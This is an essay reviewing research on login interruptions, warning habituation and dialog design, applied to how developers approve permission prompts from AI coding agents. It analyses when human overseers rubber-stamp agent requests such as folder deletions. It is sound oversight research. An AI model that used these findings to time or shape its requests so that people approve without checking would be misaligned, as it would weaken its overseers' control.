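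Haste may also have contributed, because the sooner students finished typing, the sooner they could return to the words in the game. People who hurry usually make more mistakes, but the success rate for laptop passwords was 99.92% when logging in was the only task and 99.95% in the game. This is weak evidence against haste, since there was almost no room for the rate to rise and students could soon type the password from habit. The 99.92% figure is also odd. If 43 students tried each method twice, a single failure in 86 attempts would have lowered the rate to 98.8%. Either the students practised more than the paper describes or the researchers calculated the rate in some other way.

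Having the students log in alone again after the last game would have helped show whether they got faster through practice or by hurrying. Times still around 5 seconds would have meant practice, and slower times would have meant they had been hurrying.

The researchers could also have missed some interference. They timed logins from the student's first action, which left out any delay between seeing the request and starting to type, where the bottleneck theory predicts one. They recorded how accurately students repeated the words but did not report it, so students may have repeated them less accurately while the logins sped up. Repeating the words may also have been too easy to cause interference, and Subils and colleagues suggest using faster speech or full sentences in later studies.

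The students got faster at logging in, but they rated passwords and fingerprints lower after the game than before it. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, laptop passwords fell from 81 to 76 and fingerprints from 88 to 82. Coauthentication, which took less than a second, went from 81 to 82. Completion times alone would therefore have suggested that the interruption did no harm.

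### What people forget while they log in

Other experiments looked at the primary task, particularly the information people must remember while they log in. Most of this work uses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has one store for words and sounds, another for images and locations, and a central executive that directs attention. Researchers give people something to remember that loads one of these parts, have them authenticate, and then test what they still remember.

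In *Over-the-Shoulder Attack Resistant Graphical Authentication Schemes Impact on Working Memory*, Still and Cain (2019) studied graphical logins, which use pictures instead of typed characters and are designed so that a bystander can't learn the secret by watching. They found that logging in could disrupt working memory, but that memory for visual and spatial information was disrupted least. In *Authentication Schemes' Impact on Working Memory*, a thesis that Still supervised, Mator (2021) repeated the comparison with better control over the difficulty of the memory tasks, and added conventional passwords. Memory for visual and spatial information was again disrupted least. Passwords disrupted memory for verbal information no more than graphical logins did.

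Both results fit poorly with multiple resource theory. If tasks interfere most when they use the same kind of material, picture-based logins should mainly disrupt memory for images, and passwords memory for words. The losses may instead have a more general cause, such as too little attention to keep refreshing what one is trying to remember. That would be closer to threaded cognition's account of silent repetition. Mator calls the findings unintuitive and asks for more research, which seems right for a literature this small.

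The kind of response that authentication requires can still affect how disruptive it is. *Biometric Authentication on a Mobile Device* (Trewin, Swart et al., 2012) compared passwords with voice, face and gesture recognition. Speaking a PIN was the quickest way to provide a biometric sample, but people's short-term memory was better when the phone checked their face. One plausible reason is that people can't silently rehearse words while saying a number aloud. Predicted login time therefore can't be used as a substitute for predicted disruption.

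Timing might reduce the loss. In *Ask Me Again But Don't Annoy Me*, Agarwal, Khan and Hengartner tested phone prompts that ask users to prove their identity again in the middle of a task. They varied the prompts' transparency and tried an optional delay before the prompts appeared. According to *Evaluating Re-authentication Strategies for Smartphones*, the thesis version of this work, people used the delay to finish what they were doing. But the designs did not differ significantly in how much time they added to the task or to switching back to it. With 30 participants, the studies could have missed a moderate benefit. Using the delay this way fits the research on warnings before an interruption, in which people given a few seconds look for a good place to stop.

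### Diaries of logins at work

Laboratory studies provide little evidence of how often people authenticate in ordinary life or how they adapt to it. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) asked 23 employees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write down every authentication for 24 hours, and later interviewed 22 of them. The employees recorded 528 authentications, an average of 23 per person, with a range from 4 to 40. Something went wrong in 48 cases (9.1%), and half of those were typing mistakes.

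The logins themselves took little of the day. *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014), the full report on the same employees, estimates that logging in to a web email program takes about 14 seconds when typing a username and password, and about 5 seconds with a password manager. At 14 seconds each, 23 logins would take a little over five minutes. Some employees found that they had authenticated less often than they expected.

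They were frustrated anyway, and failed logins were only part of the reason. Steves and colleagues compared logins by the number of items a person had to supply, such as a username, a password and a code from a token:

| Items required | Logins with problems | Average frustration |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.2% | 1.58 |
| Two | 8.9% | 1.62 |
| Three | 6.7% | 2.25 |
| Four | 36.4% | 2.36 |

Logins with three items went wrong slightly less often than logins with one or two, but frustrated people more. Steves and colleagues conclude that even a successful login creates a "wall of disruption", because people have to leave their work and then get back into it. They name four things that make the disruption worse: trouble finding or remembering the password, lack of control over when to log in, complicated rules, and time.

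The interviews support the idea that authentication makes people forget what they were doing. Some employees told Sasse and colleagues that after logging in, they could not remember what they had meant to do. One described going to fetch a security token, getting into a conversation in the hallway, and returning with a "little more fuzzy" idea of the message they had planned to write. But these are recollections from volunteers at one agency, most of them researchers trained in computer science. Nobody timed how long the employees took to resume work after a login, so we can't use the diary to check whether the theories predict that time correctly.

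The diary is more informative about avoidance. Employees saved up tasks that needed the same login, or kept clicking "check mail" so that the system wouldn't log them out. Two gave up their work laptops because the encrypted disk required an additional login. Others put off sending an email from home until they had enough work to justify connecting. Steves and colleagues found that the employees cared about security and would not deliberately compromise it, so they gave up some productivity instead. None of the interference theories would have predicted this, because they begin with an interruption that has already arrived, while these employees were planning their day around interruptions they expected.

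The number of logins probably varies a lot with the job and the method of counting. Steves and colleagues suspect their own figure is too low, because many employees recorded nothing outside work. Mare, Baker and Gummeson gave 26 people a wearable diary for *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life* and counted authentications to doors and cars as well as computers. A quarter of the recorded authentications used a physical object such as a car key, and a count of passwords alone would miss these.

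Preferences are also hard to forecast from a usability score. Frank Stajano, one of the researchers behind the kiosk model, also led Pico, a project to replace passwords with a device that remembers a separate secret for each account. People complained about passwords but did not take to the prototypes. Stajano (2026), in *Users are not ungrateful*, explains that they already had ways of coping, such as notebooks and passwords saved in the browser. Pico worked with only some of their accounts, so it added another method to manage. He connects this to the "compliance budget", the idea that people have a limited capacity for following security measures and must divide it among competing demands. A model that scores one login at a time leaves out users' existing ways of coping and the other demands on that capacity.

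### Speed as the measure of success

These studies give designers reasonable estimates of how long a login takes and which methods people find less annoying, and rougher evidence about what an interruption makes people forget. They did not measure the quality of people's judgement. Entering a password takes little judgement, because the password is either right or wrong and the computer rejects a wrong one. A fast successful login is also better than a slow one, whereas a fast decision to approve something is not necessarily better.

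The kiosk test did contain decisions of that kind. Three of its ten tasks asked people to press a button to confirm that their luggage followed the rules on forbidden items, liquids and size. Glass and colleagues had supplied the luggage. The small suitcase held two shirts, two paperbacks and toiletries in containers under 100 ml, and the experimenter told people that the large one contained no forbidden materials. Confirming was apparently always the right answer, so the test had no bad requests from which to calculate a catch rate. The researchers scored these three tasks by completion time, like the other seven, so anyone who pressed the button without reading the question improved their group's results.

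## Experiments on security warnings that interrupt a task

The first experiment in *More Harm Than Good?* included requests that people should have refused, which the airport kiosk test did not. Jenkins and colleagues used permission warnings like those Chrome shows when someone installs a browser extension, and measured how well people judged them.

### Judging warnings while remembering a code

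The 24 participants first learned which permissions to treat as malicious and repeated a quiz until they classified every permission correctly. They then lay in a brain scanner and answered 54 warnings with a trackball. They had to reject any warning that listed a malicious permission and accept all the others.

The warnings came in three blocks of 18, in random order. In one block, people spent five seconds memorising a seven-digit code, answered a warning, and then picked the code out of a list. In another, they picked out the code before the warning appeared. The remaining block had no codes.

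| When the warning appeared | Wrong answers | Average per person, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| While people held a code in memory | 22.92% | 4.1 |
| Just after they picked out the code | 8.80% | 1.6 |
| With no memory task | 7.41% | 1.3 |

Coming straight from another task did little or no harm. The gap between 8.80% and 7.41% could easily be chance, though the data would also fit a true gap of about 5 percentage points. Holding the code in mind during the decision roughly tripled the errors. A fixed penalty for switching tasks can't explain this increase, because people switched from a code to a warning in both blocks with codes. Jenkins and colleagues explain it with the bottleneck and capacity theories. Threaded cognition explains it more specifically, because silently repeating a code and recalling a list of permissions both occupy memory.

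If the developer with the unfinished email stops writing and leaves the sentence on the screen, they have little to remember, and their decision about the deletion should hardly suffer. If they are trying to remember an order number to type into another window when the prompt appears, their situation is much closer to that of the people who had to remember a code.

Catch rates can't be calculated from the error rates alone, because the error rates count both malicious requests that users accepted and harmless ones they rejected. Suppose half the requests were malicious. An error rate of 22.92% could then mean that users caught 54% of the malicious requests and rejected no harmless ones, or that they caught every malicious request and rejected 46% of the harmless ones. A developer who only made the second kind of error would get annoyed and slow the agent down, but would never let it delete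 the wrong folder.

Time pressure may have contributed too. Each warning stayed on screen for about seven seconds, and sometimes for as few as four. The limit was the same in all three blocks, but people holding a code in memory probably thought more slowly, so it could have caused them to make more errors. Approval prompts normally have no such limit, so the same memory load might delay a developer's answer without making it worse.

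The published statistics also overstate the certainty somewhat, because they treat the 432 answers in each block as independent although only 24 people gave them. The main result would probably hold under a better analysis, since the test statistic (40.4) is more than ten times the threshold for significance. But the pooled figures don't show how the errors were spread across people. Holding the code added 67 errors in total, and eight people guessing at random would make about 72, so interference might affect most people a little or a few people severely.

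### Brain activity and recall

Jenkins and colleagues used the scanner to test an explanation for the errors. They predicted that the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and helps people recall facts, would be less active when people judged warnings while holding a code in memory, because they would recall less of what they had learned about the permissions. It was less active, and the people whose activity fell the most tended to make the most additional errors. The change in activity explained 26.9% of the variation between people in how much worse they did with a code than with warnings alone.

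That percentage is very imprecise. With 24 people, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 2% to 58%.

The researchers report a similar figure, 22.1%, for the comparison with warnings that came after the code, but it is harder to interpret because they used scans from when people were rehearsing the code, before any warning appeared. The comparison therefore shows that the region was more active when people only held a code than when they held a code and judged a warning. It doesn't show whether people recalled the permissions better once they no longer needed the code. A more relevant supplementary analysis found that activity during a warning that followed the code was about the same as during a warning with no memory task.

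Even a precise correlation would not establish what causes the errors. The medial temporal lobe also helps people hold information over short delays, so a change in its activity may not reflect a change in recall. And people who stopped trying to judge the warnings would recall less as a result. A cheaper test would be to print the list of malicious permissions beside half of the warnings. If failed recall causes the errors, the list should remove most of them, even while people are holding a code in memory.

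### Ignoring a message in the browser

The second experiment in *More Harm Than Good?* was much larger and more realistic. Jenkins and colleagues paid 856 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1 each to help build a video archive. People watched a 30-second commercial, summarised it on a second website, waited while the site "processed" the video, and copied a confirmation code to a payment page. During the task, each person saw one message offering to remove unwanted software, identical to a real one in Chrome. The researchers chose nine moments to show the message, with help from Chrome's security engineers, and about 95 people saw it at each.

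| Situation | Moment | Ignored the message |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | For a page to load | 22.11% |
| Waiting | For the site to process the video | 24.47% |
| Between tasks | After the video | 43.75% |
| Between tasks | When the first page loaded | 44.79% |
| Between tasks | On moving to the second website | 46.32% |
| Mid-task | On the way to close the window | 74.47% |
| Mid-task | While typing the summary | 77.89% |
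| Mid-task | During the video | 79.38% |
| Mid-task | While transferring the code | 87.23% |

On average, about 80% of people ignored the message in the middle of a task, 45% between tasks and 23% while waiting. The low rate during waiting may partly reflect the setting, because someone looking at a blank page has nothing else to click and might suspect that answering the message will make the page load. People who were already closing the window, however, had very little time to respond. After the researchers adjusted for how long the message stayed up, people still ignored it less often at every waiting or between-task moment than at any mid-task one.

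The timing of a message's first appearance also seems to matter. The message stayed on the page until people answered it or left, so those who saw it ten seconds into the video could still answer when the video ended. Only 21% of them ever answered, compared with 56% of those who first saw it at the end. People who have decided to ignore a message apparently don't reconsider at the next convenient moment. An approval prompt that appears mid-task and stays on screen may therefore be answered less often than one that first appears at a break.

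This experiment recorded only whether people ignored the message, which is a different failure from the one measured in the scanner. In a pilot test, some people had pressed "Dismiss" because they reasonably suspected that the message was itself malware, so the researchers counted either button as a response. As a result, someone who agreed to the clean-up without reading the message counted as a success.

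That scoring is almost backwards for an approval prompt. If the developer ignores a request to delete a folder, the agent is delayed but the folder is safe, whereas the prompt has failed if the developer approves the request unread. Showing prompts when people are more likely to respond could therefore get the agent faster answers without raising the share of bad requests that people catch.

The only evidence about how carefully people responded comes from their mouse movements. People who answered while waiting or between tasks moved the cursor more slowly, and strayed further from the straight line to the button, than those who answered mid-task. Jenkins and colleagues take this as a sign that they were reading and thinking. But the analysis could include only the 380 people who answered. The 77 who answered mid-task were a minority of those interrupted at that point, and they may be people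 who tend to clear pop-ups quickly. Someone waiting for a page to load also has no reason to hurry, whether or not they are reading.

### Following security training in the middle of a task

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *When Training Gets Trumped*, measured the quality of the response. They set up a working company with its own website, products and accounts, and gave 237 students three hours of security training before a consulting project there. The students had to score 100% on a quiz about the company's password rules, which required at least 15 characters, upper and lower case letters, a number and a special character, and banned dictionary words.

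The researchers randomly assigned 121 students to start compiling a financial report immediately. About five minutes in, these students needed sales figures from the accounting system, which required them to create a new password before continuing. The other 116 watched a five-minute video on the history of e-commerce and created the password before they received the instructions for the report. The interrupted students' passwords scored an average of 3.01 out of five points, one for each rule, while the others' scored 3.94, which is 31% higher.

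The researchers conclude that interference stopped the interrupted students from recalling and applying their training. But all the students had been given a copy of the password rules to keep, so any who forgot the rules could look them up. The interrupted students may have remembered the rules and not wanted to spend time on a 15-character password with a report half done. The groups also differed in more than timing, because students in the video group heard in advance that they would need a password, while the others encountered the requirement as an obstacle.

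Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large among 237 people. The lack of independent replication is a bigger concern, because Jenkins, Anderson and Vance worked on all three experiments. The closest support from other researchers is the phishing experiment that Williams and colleagues describe. It also scored answers as right or wrong, but its participants sorted emails and filled in a survey side by side.

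### Interruptions that people handle faster

An older experiment suggests the opposite, at least on speed. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people short tasks such as adding four numbers mentally or filling in a registration form. From time to time, a window covered the work, and participants had to choose a headline for a news summary or decide whether to trade a stock. Half of them saw the window in the middle of a task and half saw it between tasks.

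The people interrupted mid-task spent 23.9 seconds on a news summary, compared with 28.0 for the others, and 15.5 seconds on a stock decision, compared with 18.6. They were about 15% faster, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (*p* < 0.087). Bailey and Konstan suggest that people hurried to get back to their task. They did not score the answers because they thought neither kind of request had an objectively right one, so nobody knows whether the faster decisions were worse.

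*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this result with research on mental workload, which assumes that people do worse on a second task as the first becomes more demanding. It suggests that interruption researchers often assume people switch tasks completely, while workload researchers assume they do both at once.

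The distinction helps reconcile the faster answers with the scanner experiment, where people had to keep the code in mind. But someone halfway through a sum also has something to remember, and the people Bailey and Konstan interrupted during sums handled the requests as quickly as those interrupted during easier tasks. Perhaps they stopped trying to remember the partial sum. Interrupted sums took 39.1 seconds of working time instead of 31.5, and the extra 7.6 seconds is long enough to redo part of the addition. A developer might likewise give the prompt their full attention, even if the email then takes longer.

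The group that got requests mid-task also made twice as many errors on the main tasks, with as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suspect that people were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If they are right, a developer who expects approval prompts could write a worse email even when none arrives.

### When AI assistants interrupt programmers

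Researchers have recently begun testing the timing of unrequested help from AI programming assistants. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, logged 398 offers of such help to 18 computer science students. The students used 53% of the offers, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They used offers more often after pasting in several lines of code (73%) or running the program (67%).

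Some apparent task boundaries were bad times to interrupt. Students ignored about half the offers that followed a finished block of code, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else. The assistant also treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign that the student had attention to spare, but students said they were often thinking hard then. An agent that held its approval prompts until the user stopped typing could easily interrupt them while they were concentrating.

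In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers working on their own projects for five days. The developers took up 52% of the 155 offers that came after they committed code (saved a finished set of changes), but only 31% of the 39 that came after they declined an edit by the AI. The researchers attribute the difference to timing, but the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the new code. After a declined edit, it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down, which one participant compared to an advertisement. To isolate timing, the researchers would have had to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

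Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant started the exchange and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. The researchers present this as a gain in efficiency. More of the suggestions in the assistant-started exchanges were patches ready to apply, which would explain some of the gap. The researchers had no access to the code, so they could not check whether the accepted suggestions were good. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. The shorter time could mean that the decisions were easier or that developers made them less carefully.

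Other studies report large benefits from better timing, again measured by what users like or accept. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) summarises two of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 65 participants, an assistant that adapted to what the programmer was doing reached 90% preference, compared with 47% for a version that kept offering help. Al Awad and colleagues used feedback from developers to delay code suggestions, and the share accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions while a developer is typing rapidly or making frequent corrections.

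Waiting for a task boundary still helps AI assistants get programmers' attention, provided the software can recognise a real one, but it hasn't been shown to prevent rubber-stamping. Programmers lose little by ignoring a suggestion, and they should accept a larger share of suggestions when a tool makes fewer and times them better. But an agent that needs permission can only postpone its request, not drop it, and a higher approval rate might only mean that people are checking less.

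### Finding a boundary while an agent works

A commit marks a break in the programmer's own work, but an agent asks for permission when its own task requires it, which may be unrelated to what the user is doing by then.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people spend these waits. The 12 daily users interviewed found it hard to guess how long an agent would take. One said it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researchers then observed 16 people using agents to build small web tools or generate videos. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. They mentioned answering a manager's questions, catching up on email and shopping for a gift.

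In the browser experiment, the best time to show a message was while people were waiting, presumably because they had nothing else to do. People waiting for an agent are idle only some of the time. They may still be watching if a prompt arrives after 20 seconds, but they may be in the middle of an email if it arrives after five minutes.

One remedy is to give people a reason to stay, such as a side chat where they can ask about the agent's work and plan the next step. When the researchers added one, people left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Users also reported a higher mental workload, partly from making sense of the chat's suggestions. The interviewees had firmly rejected anything that popped up and demanded attention, as most approval prompts do. The researchers didn't test whether people who stay make better decisions about an agent's actions, but those people should at least remember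 more clearly what they asked for.

Another remedy is to hold each prompt until the user returns to the agent or finishes what they are doing. If a user reaches a break every four minutes and prompts arrive at random, each prompt waits two minutes on average, and ten prompts handled one at a time leave the agent idle for 20 minutes. The user also has longer to forget the original instruction, but by the memory-for-goals equation, the effect is small. Lengthening the gap from 10 minutes to 12 lowers the goal's activation by ½ ln(12/10), or about 0.09. The main drawback is the agent's idle time. Saving several prompts for the same break would reduce it, as long as the agent has other work it can do without permission.

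## Experiments and field studies on repeated warnings

Delaying a prompt until a better moment won't help if users have seen so many harmless prompts that they no longer look at them. This decline in response is called habituation. Unlike interference, which ends with the task that causes it, habituation builds up from one prompt to the next, even in someone with nothing else to do, and rest only partly reverses it.

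Suppose the developer from the earlier example has approved 60 harmless prompts this week, and the request to delete the folder is the 61st. If interference is the problem, they should check the request properly as long as it arrives after they finish the email. If habituation is the problem, they will barely look at it even after the email is finished, and only fewer prompts or different-looking ones should help. They may also have concluded that the agent's requests are nearly always harmless, in which case a new layout shouldn't help much, because it doesn't make a harmful request any more likely.

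*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes habituation from habit. Habituation is an unconscious loss of attention, while a habit is a learned action, such as pressing Enter whenever a prompt appears. Frequent prompts could produce both. Changing the prompt's colour might restore attention without breaking the habit if the same key still approves the action.

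### Attention to repeated warnings

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The 25 participants each viewed 560 images, according to Techworks' *MRI shows our brain shuts down when we see security warnings*. Activity fell less when the warning changed its appearance each time, which the researchers call a polymorphic design. A second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, had the same result.

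Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people for five days. In daily half-hour scanner sessions, participants rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the others alternated between four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. An eye tracker counted how many times people's gaze came to rest on each warning, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

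People recovered some of this attention overnight. Within a day, they made about 0.25 fewer of these pauses with each repetition, a drop of 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. By the next day they had regained 0.37, roughly half the loss. Attention to the varying warnings declined more slowly during the day but recovered no better overnight.

Spending less time looking at a warning doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. The warnings' wording never changed, so people who remembered one from the day before needed less time to rate it and missed no new information. A developer who recognises the project's test command at a glance is in a similar position.

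### Three weeks of phone permissions

In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues measured the decisions of 102 students using an Android app store that the researchers had built. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos, and the instructions said they could lose course credit for reviewing too many apps with these permissions. The warning's layout stayed the same for 55 students and kept changing for the other 47.

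Both groups of students refused 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the group with the fixed layout refused 55% and the group with the changing layout refused 76%. Interference doesn't easily explain the decline, because the students' task was installing apps throughout, and there is no obvious reason it would have become more demanding.

The researchers fitted a model to the log odds of refusing a risky app (the logarithm of the odds). If *n* is the number of warnings a student has already seen, and we leave out the effect of rest, their estimates give

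fixed layout: log odds = 2.08 − 0.027 × *n*

changing layout: log odds = 2.32 − 0.012 × *n*

The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or about 71 in total. For the fixed layout, the equation gives a catch rate of 89% at the start and 54% after 71 warnings. For the changing layout, it gives 91% at the start and 81% after 71 warnings, and the second figure is somewhat higher than the students' catch rate by the end.

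Unlike the equations for interference, these predict the catch rate directly, but extending them to coding agents would be risky. A developer who gets 50 prompts a day would reach 200 in four days, where the first equation predicts a catch rate of about 3%. Nobody has tested whether the decline continues that far. The students also saw warnings a few at a time, and 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, probably a far higher share than a coding agent's user would see. The measured factors explained only about 10% of the variation in decisions. Adding stable differences between students raised this to 35%, so a forecast for an average user could be badly wrong for any particular user.

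A break of a day or more raised the log odds by 0.79, as much as 29 warnings had lowered them. The estimate is imprecise, and is statistically significant only if we rule out in advance that rest could make people less careful. Impatience might also explain why students became less strict during a session, since a student who refused an app had to find another one to complete the assignment.

Students who accepted a forbidden permission suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true for both groups, yet the students with changing layouts stayed more careful. That is a good argument that appearance matters. But that group's catch rate still fell by 11 points, compared with 32 in the other group, and false alarms could explain some of that 11-point drop. The researchers scored only the risky apps, so the changing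 layouts might also have made students refuse more safe ones.

### Dialogs that force attention

Software can also make people look at the important part of a dialog before they can approve it. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on people who thought they were being paid to review online games. One game's website showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software from Microsoft or, for some participants, from "Miicr0s0ft". In a second experiment, the game asked for permission to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer.

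Some versions of the dialog highlighted the important line and disabled the approve button for several seconds. Another made people retype the line. The researchers' counts give these refusal rates:

| Request | Version of the dialog | Suspicious requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install software | Plain | 39% | 37% |
| Install software | Highlight and 5-second delay | 69% | 40% |
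| Install software | Retype the publisher | 68% | 40% |
| Grant permission | Plain | 49% | 43% |
| Grant permission | Highlight and 5-second delay | 73% | 64% |
| Grant permission | Highlight and 10-second delay | 81% | 76% |
| Grant permission | Retype the permission | 93% | 77% |

With the plain installation dialog, people refused the fake publisher about as often as the real one, as we would expect if they weren't checking. The delay raised the catch rate by 30 percentage points and barely changed the false refusal rate. In the permission experiment, however, the 10-second delay raised both rates by about 33 percentage points, so people became more reluctant to approve any request without getting better at telling the requests apart. Only 28 to 37 people saw each delayed or retyped version in each scenario, so these percentages are rough.

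The difference may come from what people had to notice. A misspelled company name is obvious once someone reads it, whereas judging a permission requires some idea of what a game needs. Many approval prompts are more like the permission. Making the developer retype `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` would ensure they had read the command, but they still wouldn't know which folder it would delete.

Everyone in those two experiments saw the dialog only once. In a third experiment, 872 people answered a meaningless dialog repeatedly. For the first two and a half minutes, only "yes" worked. Then a line of text that had been counting the dialogs told people to press "no" to finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared, and about 60% never did. With the versions that forced attention, 44% to 74% pressed "no" immediately. A yellow-on-black highlight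 without a delay did little better than the plain dialog.

This test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the instructions told people to answer as many dialogs as they could and reading the line had never been useful. It also had no group with little exposure, so it couldn't show how much of the failure came from repetition. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such a group. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. It had no such effect with two versions that made people interact with the changed text.

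These versions take extra time. One required people to swipe the mouse across the line, which still added 3 to 4 seconds after they had learned how. At 50 prompts a day, that adds up to about three minutes, a reasonable delay if it prevents even an occasional disaster. But a developer who resents the delay can choose "always allow", which these dialogs didn't offer.

### Harmless notifications that resemble warnings

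People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles ones they have, an effect psychologists call generalisation. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, and less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons presented the choice as voluntary. The researchers suggest that years of licence agreements had taught people to click "accept". This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they varied the dialog, not how many agreements people had seen before.

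Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, varied the exposure. They paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification reported the person's score and required a click to continue. Each participant saw one security message, either after the first picture or after 14 of these notifications, except for a comparison group that saw a yellow duck instead. The published odds imply that people clicked through the messages at about these rates:

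| Security message | Without earlier notifications | After 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Share your location | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | 3% | 3% |

Click-through rose only for the first two messages, which looked most like the score notification. Fatigue seems an unlikely cause, because people responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as without any.

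Similarity isn't the only possible explanation, though, because users also had to approve different things in each message. People who almost never agree to save an unknown program may simply consider it too dangerous. The increase for browser extensions is uncertain, as the 95% interval is consistent with no effect. The paper reports no change in response times for the program-file message, although its statistics show that people got faster (*p* = 0.021). A cleaner test would show the same request in two layouts, only one of which resembled the notification.

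If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for coding agents, which tend to use the same layout for every shell command. Sixty requests to run tests would then weaken a developer's response to the first request to delete a folder. Giving destructive commands a distinctive layout might prevent this, if that layout stayed rare.

### User Account Control in Windows Vista

The closest historical case to agent approvals is User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista. When a program tried to make a change that required administrator rights, Windows asked the user to confirm it. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* describes how much people hated these prompts, which blocked all other work until the user responded.

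Microsoft reported that people saw a prompt in half of their sessions during Vista's first several months and in a third by August 2008, according to OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control*. The number of applications and tasks that triggered prompts fell by 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, according to figures quoted in Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008). Much of the improvement came from changes to software that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. Microsoft presents this as a benefit of the prompts, which had made those requirements visible.

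Windows components still caused about 40% of the prompts, and Microsoft could remove many of these itself. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists tasks that no longer triggered a prompt by default in Windows 7, including installing updates from Windows Update, pairing a Bluetooth device and resetting a network adapter. Microsoft said Windows 7 would show 29% fewer prompts overall.

Microsoft's approach fits the habituation research, but these figures measure the number of prompts, not whether people judged the remaining ones better. OSNews took the decline as proof that the feature was working, and it did work on software developers. To show that it also protected users from malware, we would need to know how often users refused malicious programs before and after the change.

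Vista also showed prompts less often than coding agents do. Even at the start, half of all Vista sessions had none. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of decisions a day under manual approval. Cutting 100 daily prompts by 29% would leave 71 a day, about as many as the students in the phone experiment saw in three weeks.

### Approvals that habituation doesn't explain

People don't necessarily approve repeated prompts automatically. Cookie banners are among the most repetitive prompts on the web, and *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) randomised their design in a field experiment. When the design didn't push people towards an answer, they accepted all cookies more than half of the time, but not every time. Placing an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards the easier alternatives. This suggests that people weigh the effort of each answer, although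 always clicking the nearest button would produce a similar shift.

Other people see the danger and approve anyway. In the first experiment in *Your Attention Please*, 31 people installed the software after retyping the fake publisher's name, and 23 of them could later pick the name out of a list. In pilot tests, some people said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note that even experts who understand a warning dismiss it when they consider it unimportant. Fewer or more varied prompts would do little for these people, because they already pay attention to the warnings.

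A recent experiment with agents suggests that people also approve unsafe actions because the prompt leaves out information they need. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge 12 proposed actions each. People approved 55% of the unsafe actions with a conventional prompt, and 24% with one that restated the user's instructions and connected the action to the agent's earlier steps. Twelve decisions are too few to produce much habituation to a new kind of prompt, so habituation probably doesn't explain the high failure rate with the conventional one. But half of the actions were unsafe, which would give people a reason to stay alert, so researchers would have to run both prompts for weeks with very few unsafe actions to find out whether the better one keeps its advantage.

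## How approving a request differs from entering a password

A user who mistypes a password finds out at once because the computer keeps them out. When a user approves the wrong deletion, the prompt usually closes and the agent carries on, just as it would after a correct approval. Research on authentication as an interruption mostly counts errors that users can see, so it provides little evidence about hidden errors such as mistaken approvals.

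### What people lose when they hurry

Subils and colleagues showed students the result of every login for two seconds and updated their scores as they played, so the students knew about each mistake. If 1 in 1,000 approval prompts is harmful, a developer who gets 50 a day sees a harmful one about once every 20 working days. If they approve it, they may not notice the damage for weeks, if ever.

Someone entering a password has to type all of it, even in a hurry. Approving an agent's command takes one keypress whether the developer has studied it for 30 seconds or hasn't looked at it, so a developer under pressure can approve it without checking it.

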